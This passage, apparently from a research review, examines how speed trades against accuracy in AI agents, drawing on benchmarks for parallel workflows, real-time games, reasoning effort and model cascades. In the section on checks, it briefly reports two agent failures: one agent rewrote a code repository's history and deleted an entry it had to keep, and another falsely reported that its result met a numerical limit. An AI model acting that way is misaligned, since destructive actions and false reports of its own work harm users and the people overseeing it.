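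LAWA's main edit is to make agents that run one after another run in parallel. If agent B waits for agent A's output, LAWA can remove that link, give B the same input as A, and send both results to the agent that came after B. If A takes 4 seconds, B takes 3 and a final agent C takes 2, the original chain takes 9 seconds and the parallel version takes 4 + 2 = 6. But B no longer sees A's work, which may make the answer worse. LAWA can also remove an agent.

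A separate model, trained on the scores of earlier workflows, predicts each edited version's score. LAWA drops the versions predicted to score lower than the original, keeps those of the rest with the shortest critical path, and edits them again.

On seven benchmarks of programming, mathematics and general knowledge, LAWA's workflows averaged 9.0 seconds per question with 82.5% accuracy. AFlow, a search method that optimizes only accuracy, averaged 12.6 seconds and 81.9%. A chain of all the available agents in random order averaged 26.9 seconds and 79.1%. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* also describes LAWA as token-efficient, which fits with its removal of agents.

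Much of the time saved came from having fewer agents. On three benchmarks, LAWA's workflows took 8.7 seconds longer on average when it couldn't remove agents, and 8.4 seconds longer when it couldn't change how they were connected. The comparison doesn't include one agent working alone, which might be faster than any of these groups.

### Should training reward speed?

Developers can also train a model to divide its work well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and learns from a reward for each attempt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, include latency in this reward. Their model solves mathematics problems and marks the parts of its reasoning that can run in parallel. These parts may be subtasks that the solution needs or competing attempts at the same step. A wrong answer earns −1. The reward for a correct answer is

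$$R = 1 - 2\alpha\,\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma} + 2B$$

$T$ is the number of tokens on the longest path, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $T$, and $B$ is a bonus for parallel reasoning. The developer sets the weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no bonus, a correct answer earns 0.8 if $T$ is one standard deviation above the mean and 1.2 if it is one standard deviation below.

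Wu and colleagues train one model to act as both main agent and sub-agents, and reward it only for a correct final answer, not for speed. During training, another model labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The training doesn't penalise a helpful report when the final answer is wrong, or reward a harmful one when the answer is right. They report critical steps but don't train the model to reduce them.

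The table compares versions of both systems. The research agent answers questions from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web. The total-work figures are approximate because each is the longest path multiplied by the ratio.

| Version | Accuracy | Longest path | Ratio | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 403 steps | 1.35 | 540 steps |
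| Only the main agent trained | 70.4% | 422 steps | 1.42 | 600 steps |
| All agents trained, same credit for each | 71.0% | 323 steps | 1.39 | 450 steps |
| All agents trained, credit depends on reports | 73.5% | 244 steps | 1.71 | 420 steps |
| Maths model before reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 14,100 tokens | 1.27 | 18,000 tokens |
| Bonus for subtasks, no latency penalty | 80.3% | 16,600 tokens | 1.75 | 29,000 tokens |
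| Bonus for subtasks and latency penalty | 78.0% | 13,200 tokens | 1.60 | 21,000 tokens |

In both systems, the ratio sometimes rose while the longest path grew. Training only the main agent raised the research agent's ratio from 1.35 to 1.42, but the run became less accurate and about 5% longer. The bonus for subtasks raised the maths model's ratio from 1.27 to 1.75, but lengthened its longest path by 18%. The latency penalty more than reversed this increase in path length, but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With the penalty, the model's longest path was 6% shorter than before reinforcement learning, but it wrote about 18% more tokens in total.

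Zhang and colleagues' main speedup figure, about 1.7, is also a ratio of tokens. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, their system averaged 32,800 tokens per problem, with 19,000 on the longest path. The system took 302 seconds per problem with parallel execution and 445 without, so the speedup in wall-clock time was about 1.5. The versions trained with reinforcement learning solved 74% to 78% of these problems.

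The research agent's drop from 403 critical steps to 244 is limited evidence that a reward for correct answers also makes a group faster, because supervised training had lengthened the runs and reinforcement learning brought them back to about their original length. The original model needed 251 critical steps and 331,000 tokens per question, with an accuracy of 58.0%. The final version used 337,000 tokens and reached 73.5%, compared with 66.5% when it ran without sub-agents. Delegation therefore added 7 points of accuracy, but the time it saved is unknown because Wu and colleagues report critical steps only for the runs with sub-agents.

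## What happens when the world keeps moving while the agent thinks?

The groups of agents in the previous section worked on questions and files that stayed the same until an agent changed them, so slow thinking delayed the result but didn't make a good decision out of date. In traffic, a market or a fast game, a decision that was right when the agent started thinking can be wrong by the time it acts.

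Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, give an example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a moving snake towards food. Turning left was safe when the agent received the state of the board. But the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, and the model took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved down a square, so turning left led it into a deadly decoy.

Most benchmarks would have treated that left turn as safe, because they stop the world during each model call. Pan and colleagues compare fifteen benchmarks, and in only five does the world keep moving throughout while the model works. WebArena and OSWorld both wait. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, write the difference as a change in the reward. In simplified form:

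$$r_{\text{frozen}} = \sum_t \mathcal{R}(a_t \mid E_t) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{moving}} = \sum_t \mathcal{R}(a_t \mid E_{t+\Delta_t})$$

An agent observes the world in state $E_t$ and takes time $\Delta_t$ to choose an action $a_t$. A frozen test scores $a_t$ against $E_t$, but in a moving world the action takes effect in the later state $E_{t+\Delta_t}$. A frozen test therefore gives a slow agent credit for actions that would have come too late.

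### How many frames does a decision cost?

A simulator shows the world as a series of frames, like a film. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, convert thinking time into frames:

$$F = \lceil t \times \text{FPS} \rceil$$

Here $t$ is the thinking time in seconds, FPS is the number of frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so a decision that takes 5.46 seconds lasts 163.8 frames, rounded up to 164. The simulator plays those frames while the agent stands still, and only then carries out the action.

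They applied this rule to HAZARD, a simulation in which an agent rescues objects from a fire, a flood or a storm. Each object is worth 5 points or 1. A damaged object counts for half its value, and a destroyed one counts for nothing. The score is the share of the total value that the agent rescues, averaged here over the three disasters. The frame counts are for the average decision.

| Agent | Time per decision | Frames lost | Actions per run | Value rescued, frozen | Value rescued, moving |
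|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0 s | 0 | 26 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 77 | 11 | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 s | 120 | 9 | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 5.46 s | 164 | 7 | 45% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.94 s | 179 | 6 | 39% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.83 s | 295 | 5 | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 s | 392 | 4 | 49% | 7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rescued the most when the world paused while it thought, and the least when the world kept moving. In the moving world, the language models rank exactly in order of speed, and most do worse than the fixed rules. The ranking might be less extreme in a slower disaster, where less would change during each decision.

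Zheng and colleagues also tested an agent that calls the language model less often. The model writes a ranked list of objects to rescue, and the agent works through the list, calling the model again only if the situation has changed a lot. This agent rescued 40% of the value. The share rose to 44% when a second model checked each action while the agent carried it out. The researchers had fine-tuned the second model, so part of the four-point gain may come from that extra training.

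### Token clocks and real clocks

The number of seconds an agent takes depends on the server running its model. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring time in tokens. In its test, the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the world moves one step each time the model writes a fixed number of tokens, such as 8,000. A busy server therefore doesn't affect the result, and other researchers can repeat the test on different hardware.

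Wen and colleagues justify counting tokens instead of seconds by showing that, on DeepSeek's own service, running time rose almost perfectly in line with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token. But that rate is for one provider's models. Suppose model X writes 600 tokens per decision at 200 tokens per second, which takes 3 seconds, and model Y writes 400 tokens at 40 per second, which takes 10. Only Y acts in time if the world moves every 500 tokens, and only X does if it moves every 5 seconds.

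A token clock therefore doesn't capture the main advantage of a small, fast model, or delays from the network and slow tools. Wen and colleagues recommend their test for comparing agent designs that use the same models, and warn that comparisons between models may be unfair.

Their steps are also long in real time. At the measured rate, a step of 8,000 tokens takes about six minutes, and the tightest setting, 4,000 tokens, takes about three. By contrast, Pan and colleagues use a real clock, and their snake moves one and a half times per second.

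Measuring time with a real clock also captures delays that a token count would miss. In Pan and colleagues' version of the video game *Mario*, the model MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median response time of 0.88 seconds, but one answer in twenty took 13.64 seconds or more. Users would face the same delays, but a researcher who repeats the test next month may measure different ones.

Some tests combine the two approaches. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) pauses its simulated world during a model call, then moves the world's clock forward by the time the model spent generating. This keeps thinking times realistic while reducing the effect of outages and rate limits.

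With either kind of clock, the tester must also decide what the agent does while it thinks. Zheng and colleagues' agent stands still, while in Pan and colleagues' games the last command stays active, so Mario keeps running towards an enemy. This choice can affect how much a slow agent loses, since standing still is safe in front of a wall but not in front of a car.

### Reacting, planning, or doing both

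The Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games. In Freeway the agent crosses a road with moving cars. In Snake the food disappears after a while, and in Overcooked the agent makes soup with a partner who doesn't wait for it. If the agent hasn't chosen an action when a step ends, the game applies a default, which keeps the player moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and leaves it idle in Overcooked.

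Wen and colleagues compared three ways of building the agent:

- A reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action per step.
- A planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which may think for several steps before it produces a sequence of actions.
- A combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 keeps planning, and towards the end of each step V3 reads R1's unfinished reasoning together with the latest state of the game and chooses an action.

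They ran each agent 32 times per setting. These are the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result that any agent reached:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Planning alone is enough when the agent has plenty of time, but when time is short, the plan is out of date by the time it is finished. In one game of Snake, the planner correctly worked out that eating the nearest food would trap the snake, but the snake kept moving while it planned and hit a wall.

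The reactive agent always answers in time, but it does badly when a level requires foresight. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones, while the combined agent's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

Cutting the planner's reasoning short didn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 after 4,000 tokens and made it answer, it averaged 0.01 because it usually hadn't reached a usable action by then.

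The combined agent's advantage also has limits. In Snake at the tightest setting, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and the combined one 0.42. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard levels, the reactive agent averaged slightly higher at 4,000 tokens per step (0.42 against 0.39). The combined agent also needs to read the planner's reasoning as the model writes it, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide that access.

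Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real clock, with one step every six minutes. The combined agent again came first in all three games. This result supports the token clock for these models at this slow pace, but it is little evidence about games that move several times per second.

### How much quality is speed worth?

Kang and colleagues measured speed in milliseconds, so their tests can show the benefit of a small model. They used several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, and varied its numerical precision. A model can store and process its internal numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make it faster but less accurate.

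Their trading test replays one day of prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares from August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the agents decide whether to trade. The simulated exchange ranks them by response time, and the faster ones get better prices. The model with 14 billion parameters did best:

| Precision | Response time | Profit for the day |
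|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 8 bits, with a fifth of the layers at 4 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 8 bits, with two fifths at 4 | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 8 bits, with three fifths at 4 | 558 ms | 0% |

Speed helped until the loss of precision damaged the model's decisions. With further loss of precision, the model stopped producing usable decisions. The model with 7 billion parameters was faster but lost money: 3.3% at 16 bits, where it answered in 619 milliseconds, and 12.9% at 8 bits, where it answered in 394 milliseconds. These results all come from two shares on one day, so small differences between settings may not hold on other days.

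In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the best player was a smaller model, a 3-billion-parameter version with about a third of its layers at 4 bits, which answered in 195 milliseconds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered in 142 milliseconds but chose worse moves and finished well behind. Its extra speed did not help because a character needs about 200 milliseconds to complete an action.

Each pair of models played 40 matches. Against the 16-bit version of the same 3-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit version won 72.5% of its matches and the best mixed-precision version won 80%. The two differ by only three wins, so the evidence for the exact best setting is weak. There is much stronger evidence that using 4 bits for too many layers hurts performance, since the win rate fell to 12.5% when three fifths of the layers were at 4 bits.

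The paper's abstract describes improving the win rate "by up to 80%" and the daily yield by up to 26.52%, but both figures are final results rather than increases. The best trading setting earned 3.4 percentage points more than the plain 8-bit version.

### Why did GPT-5 fail every Time task?

Gaia2 tests agents on everyday office and phone work in 1,120 scenarios. These run on the simulated phone described in the first section, and the phone's clock advances while the agent thinks. In one of the Time tasks, the agent must message colleagues to ask who is ordering the cab, then order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The benchmark accepts an action only if it falls within a set window around the correct time.

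GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score. It solved 69.2% of the tasks that require a long series of changes, such as updating many contacts, and 79.6% of the search tasks, but it solved none of the Time tasks in three runs.

More reasoning made GPT-5 worse at these tasks. It solved 5.2% with minimal effort, 2.3% with low effort and 0% with high effort, while its scores on the other two kinds of task rose. Claude 4 Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern. It solved 8.1% without extended thinking and 8.5% with it, a difference within the margin of error. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version wrote more per step but took fewer steps, which may have kept its total time down.

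Froger and colleagues reran the Time tasks without counting thinking time, to isolate its effect. GPT-5 with high effort then solved 34.4% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 26.7%. Counting thinking time was therefore enough to turn GPT-5's lead of 7.7 percentage points into a deficit of 8.1 points.

Thinking time doesn't explain most of the failures, because GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks when thinking took no time. Some tasks require several actions within a narrow window, which is difficult in a harness that allows only one tool call per step. Other tasks are simply hard, and weaker models gained little from removing the delay. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and the delay may affect faster successors less.

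### Can a slow model prepare a fast one?

Pan and colleagues tested newer models on 180 tasks in six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. They ran the same tasks with the game paused while the model answered, running at normal speed, and running faster than normal. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards a fixed target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took 19 seconds per answer on average. Jev took about half a second. It is a decision model, which scores a given list of possible actions and doesn't write out its reasoning. These are their averages over the six games:

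| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during answers | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol's 1.5 points are probably close to what a player would score without giving any useful commands. In Snake and in the running game Temple, it had the same scores as a small model that also made almost no progress. Speeding up the game further could hardly lower its score.

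Answering quickly wasn't enough to score well either. The fastest model in the study answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, and no model scored above 16.6 at normal speed.

Pan and colleagues then had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, write short rules for the fast one, Jev, between games. GPT-6.1-sol reviewed recordings of Jev's failures, went back to saved moments in the games, and tried other actions with the game paused or slowed. One rule was to release the jump button before starting the next jump. Jev played at full speed with a draft of the rules, and GPT-6.1-sol then revised them. The researchers adopted new rules for a game only if they raised Jev's average score on a separate set of tasks. During the final test, Jev played without help from GPT-6.1-sol.

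Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games, and cost about $24 in model fees. Practice by both models seems to have been essential. Jev scored 19.4 after one round in which both practiced, but only 14.1 when GPT-6.1-sol alone practiced and 13.1 when Jev alone did. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote rules from the recordings without any practice, Jev also scored 13.1, no better than before. Pan and colleagues didn't give each version the same amount of practice, which may explain some of the difference.

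The rules also helped three models that had no part in writing them. The score of the small model StartLux 4B rose from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four fifths of that gain came from one game, Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. The larger model in the same family improved on average but got worse at two games.

Jev scored lower at normal speed with the rules than in paused games without them. The method also requires an environment that researchers can save, reset and slow down for practice. They developed the rules separately for each game, and nobody has shown that such rules help in a game the teacher hasn't studied.

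### Training under a running clock

Written rules can't specify how long a model should think in every situation. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think and when to act. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger that run on a token clock.

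Their method has three parts. The model practises in a world that moves on while it reasons. New observations enter its context in the middle of its reasoning, so it can change its mind before acting. And the clock speeds up during training. The world initially moves every 1,600 tokens, and the interval shrinks at regular points until it reaches the target. For a target of 50 tokens, each of the 16 cuts multiplies the interval by

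$$\left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{1/16} \approx 0.81$$

so the model has about a fifth less time after each cut.

The researchers compared this model with two others trained from the same starting point. One trained in a world that waits while the model thinks. The other also trained under time pressure, but with a fixed cap on its reasoning, so it always had to act before the world moved. The researchers tested all three on a Frogger task not used in training, in which the frog must cross the road and return. They classed a failure as "by waiting" if a car hit the frog while the model was thinking, and "by moving" if the model chose a fatal move.

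| Training | Tokens per step | Succeeded | Failed by waiting | Failed by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World that waits | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0% |
| World that waits | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 400 | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 50 | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Full method | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained in an environment that waits while it thinks never chose a fatal move, but at the fastest setting it always acted too late. With the reasoning cap, the model acted in time but chose fatal moves because it hadn't finished reasoning. The full method sometimes failed in both ways, but it succeeded far more often than either alternative when time was short. With 400 tokens per step, the simple cap did slightly better than the full method.

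Schneider and colleagues report average gains over the best agent without real-time training of 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on new ones. These figures appear to be percentage points of the maximum reward. The model with the fixed cap came closer to the full method, earning an average of 61% of the maximum reward on new tasks, compared with 83% for the full method.

Gradually speeding up the clock helped less on new tasks than on familiar ones. In Snake with 50 tokens per step, it raised the reward from 0.60 to 0.85 on the training tasks, but only from 0.57 to 0.60 on the new one. The method also requires control over how fast the world moves, which a developer has in a simulator but not on a real road. The study used one small model, two simple games and a clock that counted tokens, so the benefit for larger models timed in seconds is unknown.

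## When does working faster cost correctness?

In Gaia2, thinking for too long made an agent miss the right moment to act. Most office and programming tasks have no such moment, so speed matters only as much as someone values having the result sooner.

An agent that saves time by cutting useful work, such as reading the instructions properly or running the tests, produces worse results. It can save time without this harm by cutting waste, such as clicks that do nothing, a third check of a file that was already fine, or using a large, slow model for a step that a small one would get right.

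### When should an agent stop?

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task within 5 minutes, 70% within 10 and 73% within 20. A solved task is worth $50 to the user. The agent should continue as long as

$$\Delta P \times V \;>\; c \times \Delta t$$

where $\Delta P$ is the added chance of success, $V$ is the value of a solved task, $\Delta t$ is the added time, and $c$ is what a minute costs the user in waiting and computing.

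Working for 10 minutes instead of 5 adds 0.10 × $50 = $5 of expected value. Working for 20 minutes instead of 10 adds only $1.50. If a minute costs 40 cents, these extensions cost $2 and $4, so the agent should stop after 10 minutes. If a minute costs $2, the first extension costs $10, so the agent should stop after 5 minutes.

| Stop after | Chance of success | Net value at $0.40 a minute | Net value at $2 a minute |
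|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 60% | $28.00 | $20.00 |
| 10 min | 70% | $31.00 | $15.00 |
| 20 min | 73% | $28.50 | −$3.50 |

If a failure costs nothing beyond the time spent, the user who pays $2 a minute is better off giving up the 10 percentage points of success. But if a wrong result also costs $100 to repair, avoiding one is worth $150. The first extension is then worth $15, and the agent should continue even at $2 a minute.

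A reliable check of the result also changes how long the agent should work. It lets the agent stop after 5 minutes on the 60% of tasks it has solved and continue only on the rest. Out of 100 tasks, it would solve 10 of the remaining 40 in the next five minutes. For each unsolved task, that 25% chance is worth $12.50, more than the $10 that five minutes cost at $2 a minute, so continuing pays. At 40 cents a minute, it pays to work on the unsolved tasks for the full 20 minutes.

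Testers can estimate these chances from runs they already have. *CheckerBench* (2026), where agents write programs that look for faults in other programs, counts how many runs finished successfully within 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. The agents didn't know about these cutoffs, though. An agent with a real 10-minute limit might deliver something usable in time, or it might rush and fail, as GPT-4o did in Recipe2Plan.

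Agents need a long time to produce good results on some tasks. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write new tasks based on existing ones, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. If a full score were worth $50, even this large gain would justify the extra 135 minutes only if each minute cost less than about 13 cents.

### Does more reasoning lead to more success?

Users can most directly trade time for success by raising an agent's reasoning effort, if the extra reasoning helps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It compares a lower and a higher effort setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, using four models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini).

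In 21 of the 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing higher effort as reducing accuracy in the majority of runs, since the 21 may include ties. A split of 21 to 15 is close to what chance would produce if effort made no difference. The study doesn't report completion times because running so many agents in parallel can trigger providers' rate limits, which would distort the times.

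Tests of 2026 models show more benefit from high effort, but the amount varies. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. The last increase, from high to extra high, added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium, but the differences were within the margin of error.

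*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared effort settings on 25 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 17 at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at extra high, while its cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $1.89 and then $3.62. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 12, 19 and 17 at the same settings. Low effort looks like a good choice for Opus 5 on these tasks, but it seems to have made Sonnet 5 solve fewer of them. All six runs that hit the time limit were at high or extra high effort, so some of them may have failed only because they ran out of time.

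Too little effort can also make an agent skip useful attempts. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave agents four hours to improve a method for training AI models. With the Codex harness, agents typically ran 4 trial evaluations at the lowest effort level and 16 at the highest. Across the whole benchmark, 12 of the 19 configurations that scored zero used one of the two lowest effort levels.

Aggarwal and colleagues measured completion times on desktop tasks at different effort levels. Their scores include partial credit. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has longer tasks than the original OSWorld.

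| Model and benchmark | Effort | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | Low | 33.6% | 492 s |
| | Medium | 57.6% | 268 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | Low | 91.6% | 127 s |
| | Medium | 91.6% | 250 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | Low | 90.8% | 90 s |
| | Extra high | 91.6% | 127 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | High | 75.0% | 914 s |
| | Extra high | 76.9% | 1,237 s |

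A reasoning setting that wastes time on short tasks can be necessary on long ones. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort doubled the time on OSWorld without raising the score, but on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, it raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added another 0.2 points on OSWorld 2.0 and took 49% more time than medium. More reasoning does not always add time, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview was both faster and better with it.

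GPT-6 Astra's small gain on OSWorld could be due to chance, since its score at low effort varied by about 1.8 points between repeated runs. On OSWorld 2.0, extra-high effort added 1.9 points and more than five minutes. If a full score were worth $50, that gain would be worth about 95 cents, so the extra time would be worthwhile only if a minute cost less than about 18 cents.

### How can thinking less take longer?

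Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote fewer tokens per task at low effort than at medium effort (1,598 versus 4,125), but it took more steps (56 versus 32.5). At low effort, it kept repeating actions that hadn't worked, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. More thinking saved time by preventing these extra steps.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* when they turned reasoning off. They tested eight current models on tasks that each model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort.

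Higher effort on the same kind of task was also wasteful, since low effort would have succeeded. On programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 4.5 times as much at extra high effort as at low effort, partly because it made 28.4 model calls instead of 14.7. But a user who hasn't run the task at several settings doesn't know whether low effort would be enough.

Wall-clock time can rise just as steeply. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built the core of a business software system at five effort levels. It earned full marks at every level but took 204 seconds at the lowest and 1,464 at the highest. The paper cautions that this is weak evidence about the value of effort, because the model already had full marks at the lowest level and could not improve.

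Waiting before taking a screenshot can be useful. Aggarwal and colleagues shortened the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2–3 seconds to less than 30 milliseconds, and found that this can slow down the whole task because the agent may receive a screenshot before the program has reacted. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened the "Save As" window, but the screenshot it received didn't show the window. The window appeared in the next screenshot, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later.

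### Which checks are worth the time?

An agent that is short on time might skip checking its work. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, agents that checked their work, for instance by writing tests or comparing search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because an agent that is doing well has more to check.

Sun and colleagues found that agents check more at higher effort whether or not this changes the outcome. The number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks that it failed at both. Extra checking can therefore be useless, but these two groups exclude any task where it turned a failure into a success.

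A check helps only if it tests the right thing. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the result failed the benchmark's test, while the low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it checked more but rewrote the repository's history and deleted an entry that had to stay, while a run at lower effort passed.

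Cases like these may be due to chance, so they don't prove that more effort makes a task harder. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high led it to solve five tasks it had previously failed, but fail eight it had previously solved. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals happened about as often as would be expected by chance.

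They also tested a strategy similar to the reliable check in the $50 example, in which the agent starts at the lowest effort and switches to the highest only after a correctness check fails. For every model and benchmark, this strategy succeeded at least as often as using the highest effort from the start, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Part of the advantage probably comes from having two attempts instead of one.

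*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* tested an escalation rule that used evidence from a low-effort run to decide whether to try again with more effort. The rule triggered a second attempt on 64–68% of the tasks. Opus 5 had failed only 8 of the 25 tasks at low effort, so at least half of its second attempts went to tasks it had already solved. For Opus 5, the rule gave a worse result than always using low effort. Starting at low effort saves time only if the agent or user can recognise a failure.

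### A small model for the easy steps

Switching models can save more time than changing the effort setting. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 with a median time of 80 minutes, including grading, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 in 36 minutes. But a user can also use different models for different parts of a task.

Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, combined two models in a step-level cascade. A small model works on the task by default, and a large one takes over when something seems wrong. Two very small classifiers decide when to call it:

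- The stuck monitor reads the last few actions and the reasoning behind them. If the agent is repeating itself or making no progress, the large model chooses the next action.
- The milestone monitor looks for steps that complete an important part of the task. The large model then compares screenshots from before and after with the user's request. If the work has gone off course, it takes over.

The milestone monitor is meant to catch a small model that continues with the wrong task with no sign of trouble, for example after opening the wrong page. The stuck monitor is meant to reduce the time lost in failed runs. For the two small models that Wei and colleagues tested on OSWorld, failed runs took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on reverse-engineering programs, also describes long runs as failed runs that continue without progress.

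These results cover one pair of models on OSWorld. The time per task is a rough estimate from the average number of steps and the average time per request.

| Agent | Success | Steps | Time per request | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (EvoCUA-8B) | 43.3% | 30.9 | 2.6 s | 80 s | 2.2 cents |
| Large model (Kimi K2.5) | 60.1% | 22.4 | 8.3 s | 186 s | 13.2 cents |
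| Cascade of the two | 58.2% | 25.2 | 4.5 s | 113 s | 5.1 cents |

The cascade's success rate was 1.9 points below the large model's, a difference of about seven tasks that could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure of 45.8% lower latency is per request. The cascade also took more steps, so the time saved per task was closer to 39%.

The gap between the two measures was larger on WebArena, where a cascade of AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2 was 32% faster per request than GPT-5.2 alone, but only about 17% faster per task. The cascade's success rate was 58.8%, compared with 60.1% for GPT-5.2 alone.

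Calling the large model at the right moments also mattered. With the same pair of models on OSWorld, Wei and colleagues tried having the large model check progress at fixed intervals. The best interval gave a 55.1% success rate at 7 cents per task, which was worse than the cascade on both measures.

### When do slow tools favour a large model?

A small model's speed is an advantage only if the model accounts for much of the completion time. Suppose an agent has 10 minutes to explore a game. A small model takes 1 second to choose each action, and a large one takes 4. If the game responds immediately, the small model gets 600 turns and the large one 150. If the game takes 50 seconds to process each action, both get 11 turns, and the large model does better because it chooses better actions.

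Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, tested six sizes of the open model Qwen3 on four text adventure games. They added either no delay or a delay of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action. Without a delay, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion in *Detective* when given 50 to 120 seconds. With the longest delay, the 32-billion-parameter model was consistently best in all four games. The three smallest models did poorly at every delay because their extra turns didn't make up for weak decisions.

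Whether more time helps also depends on the task. In the games, scores rose clearly as the models got more time. More time made little difference when the models wrote programs that learn to classify data, because the first few versions usually determined the final quality. Running the programs takes up most of an agent's time on such a task, but the agent could stop early with little loss of quality.

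### Can an agent tell when looking further will pay?

To apply the stopping rule, an agent has to estimate its own chance of success. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied this with factual questions that a model can answer from memory or after looking up a text. A correct answer from memory earns 1 point. If the model looks something up first, the point shrinks to $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The model should therefore look further only if

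$$\gamma \times p_{\text{lookup}} \;\ge\; p_{\text{memory}}$$

where the two $p$ values are its chances of being right with and without the lookup. If the chances are 60% and 30%, a lookup pays at $\gamma = 0.65$, because 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39. It doesn't pay at $\gamma = 0.4$, where the expected reward is only 0.24.

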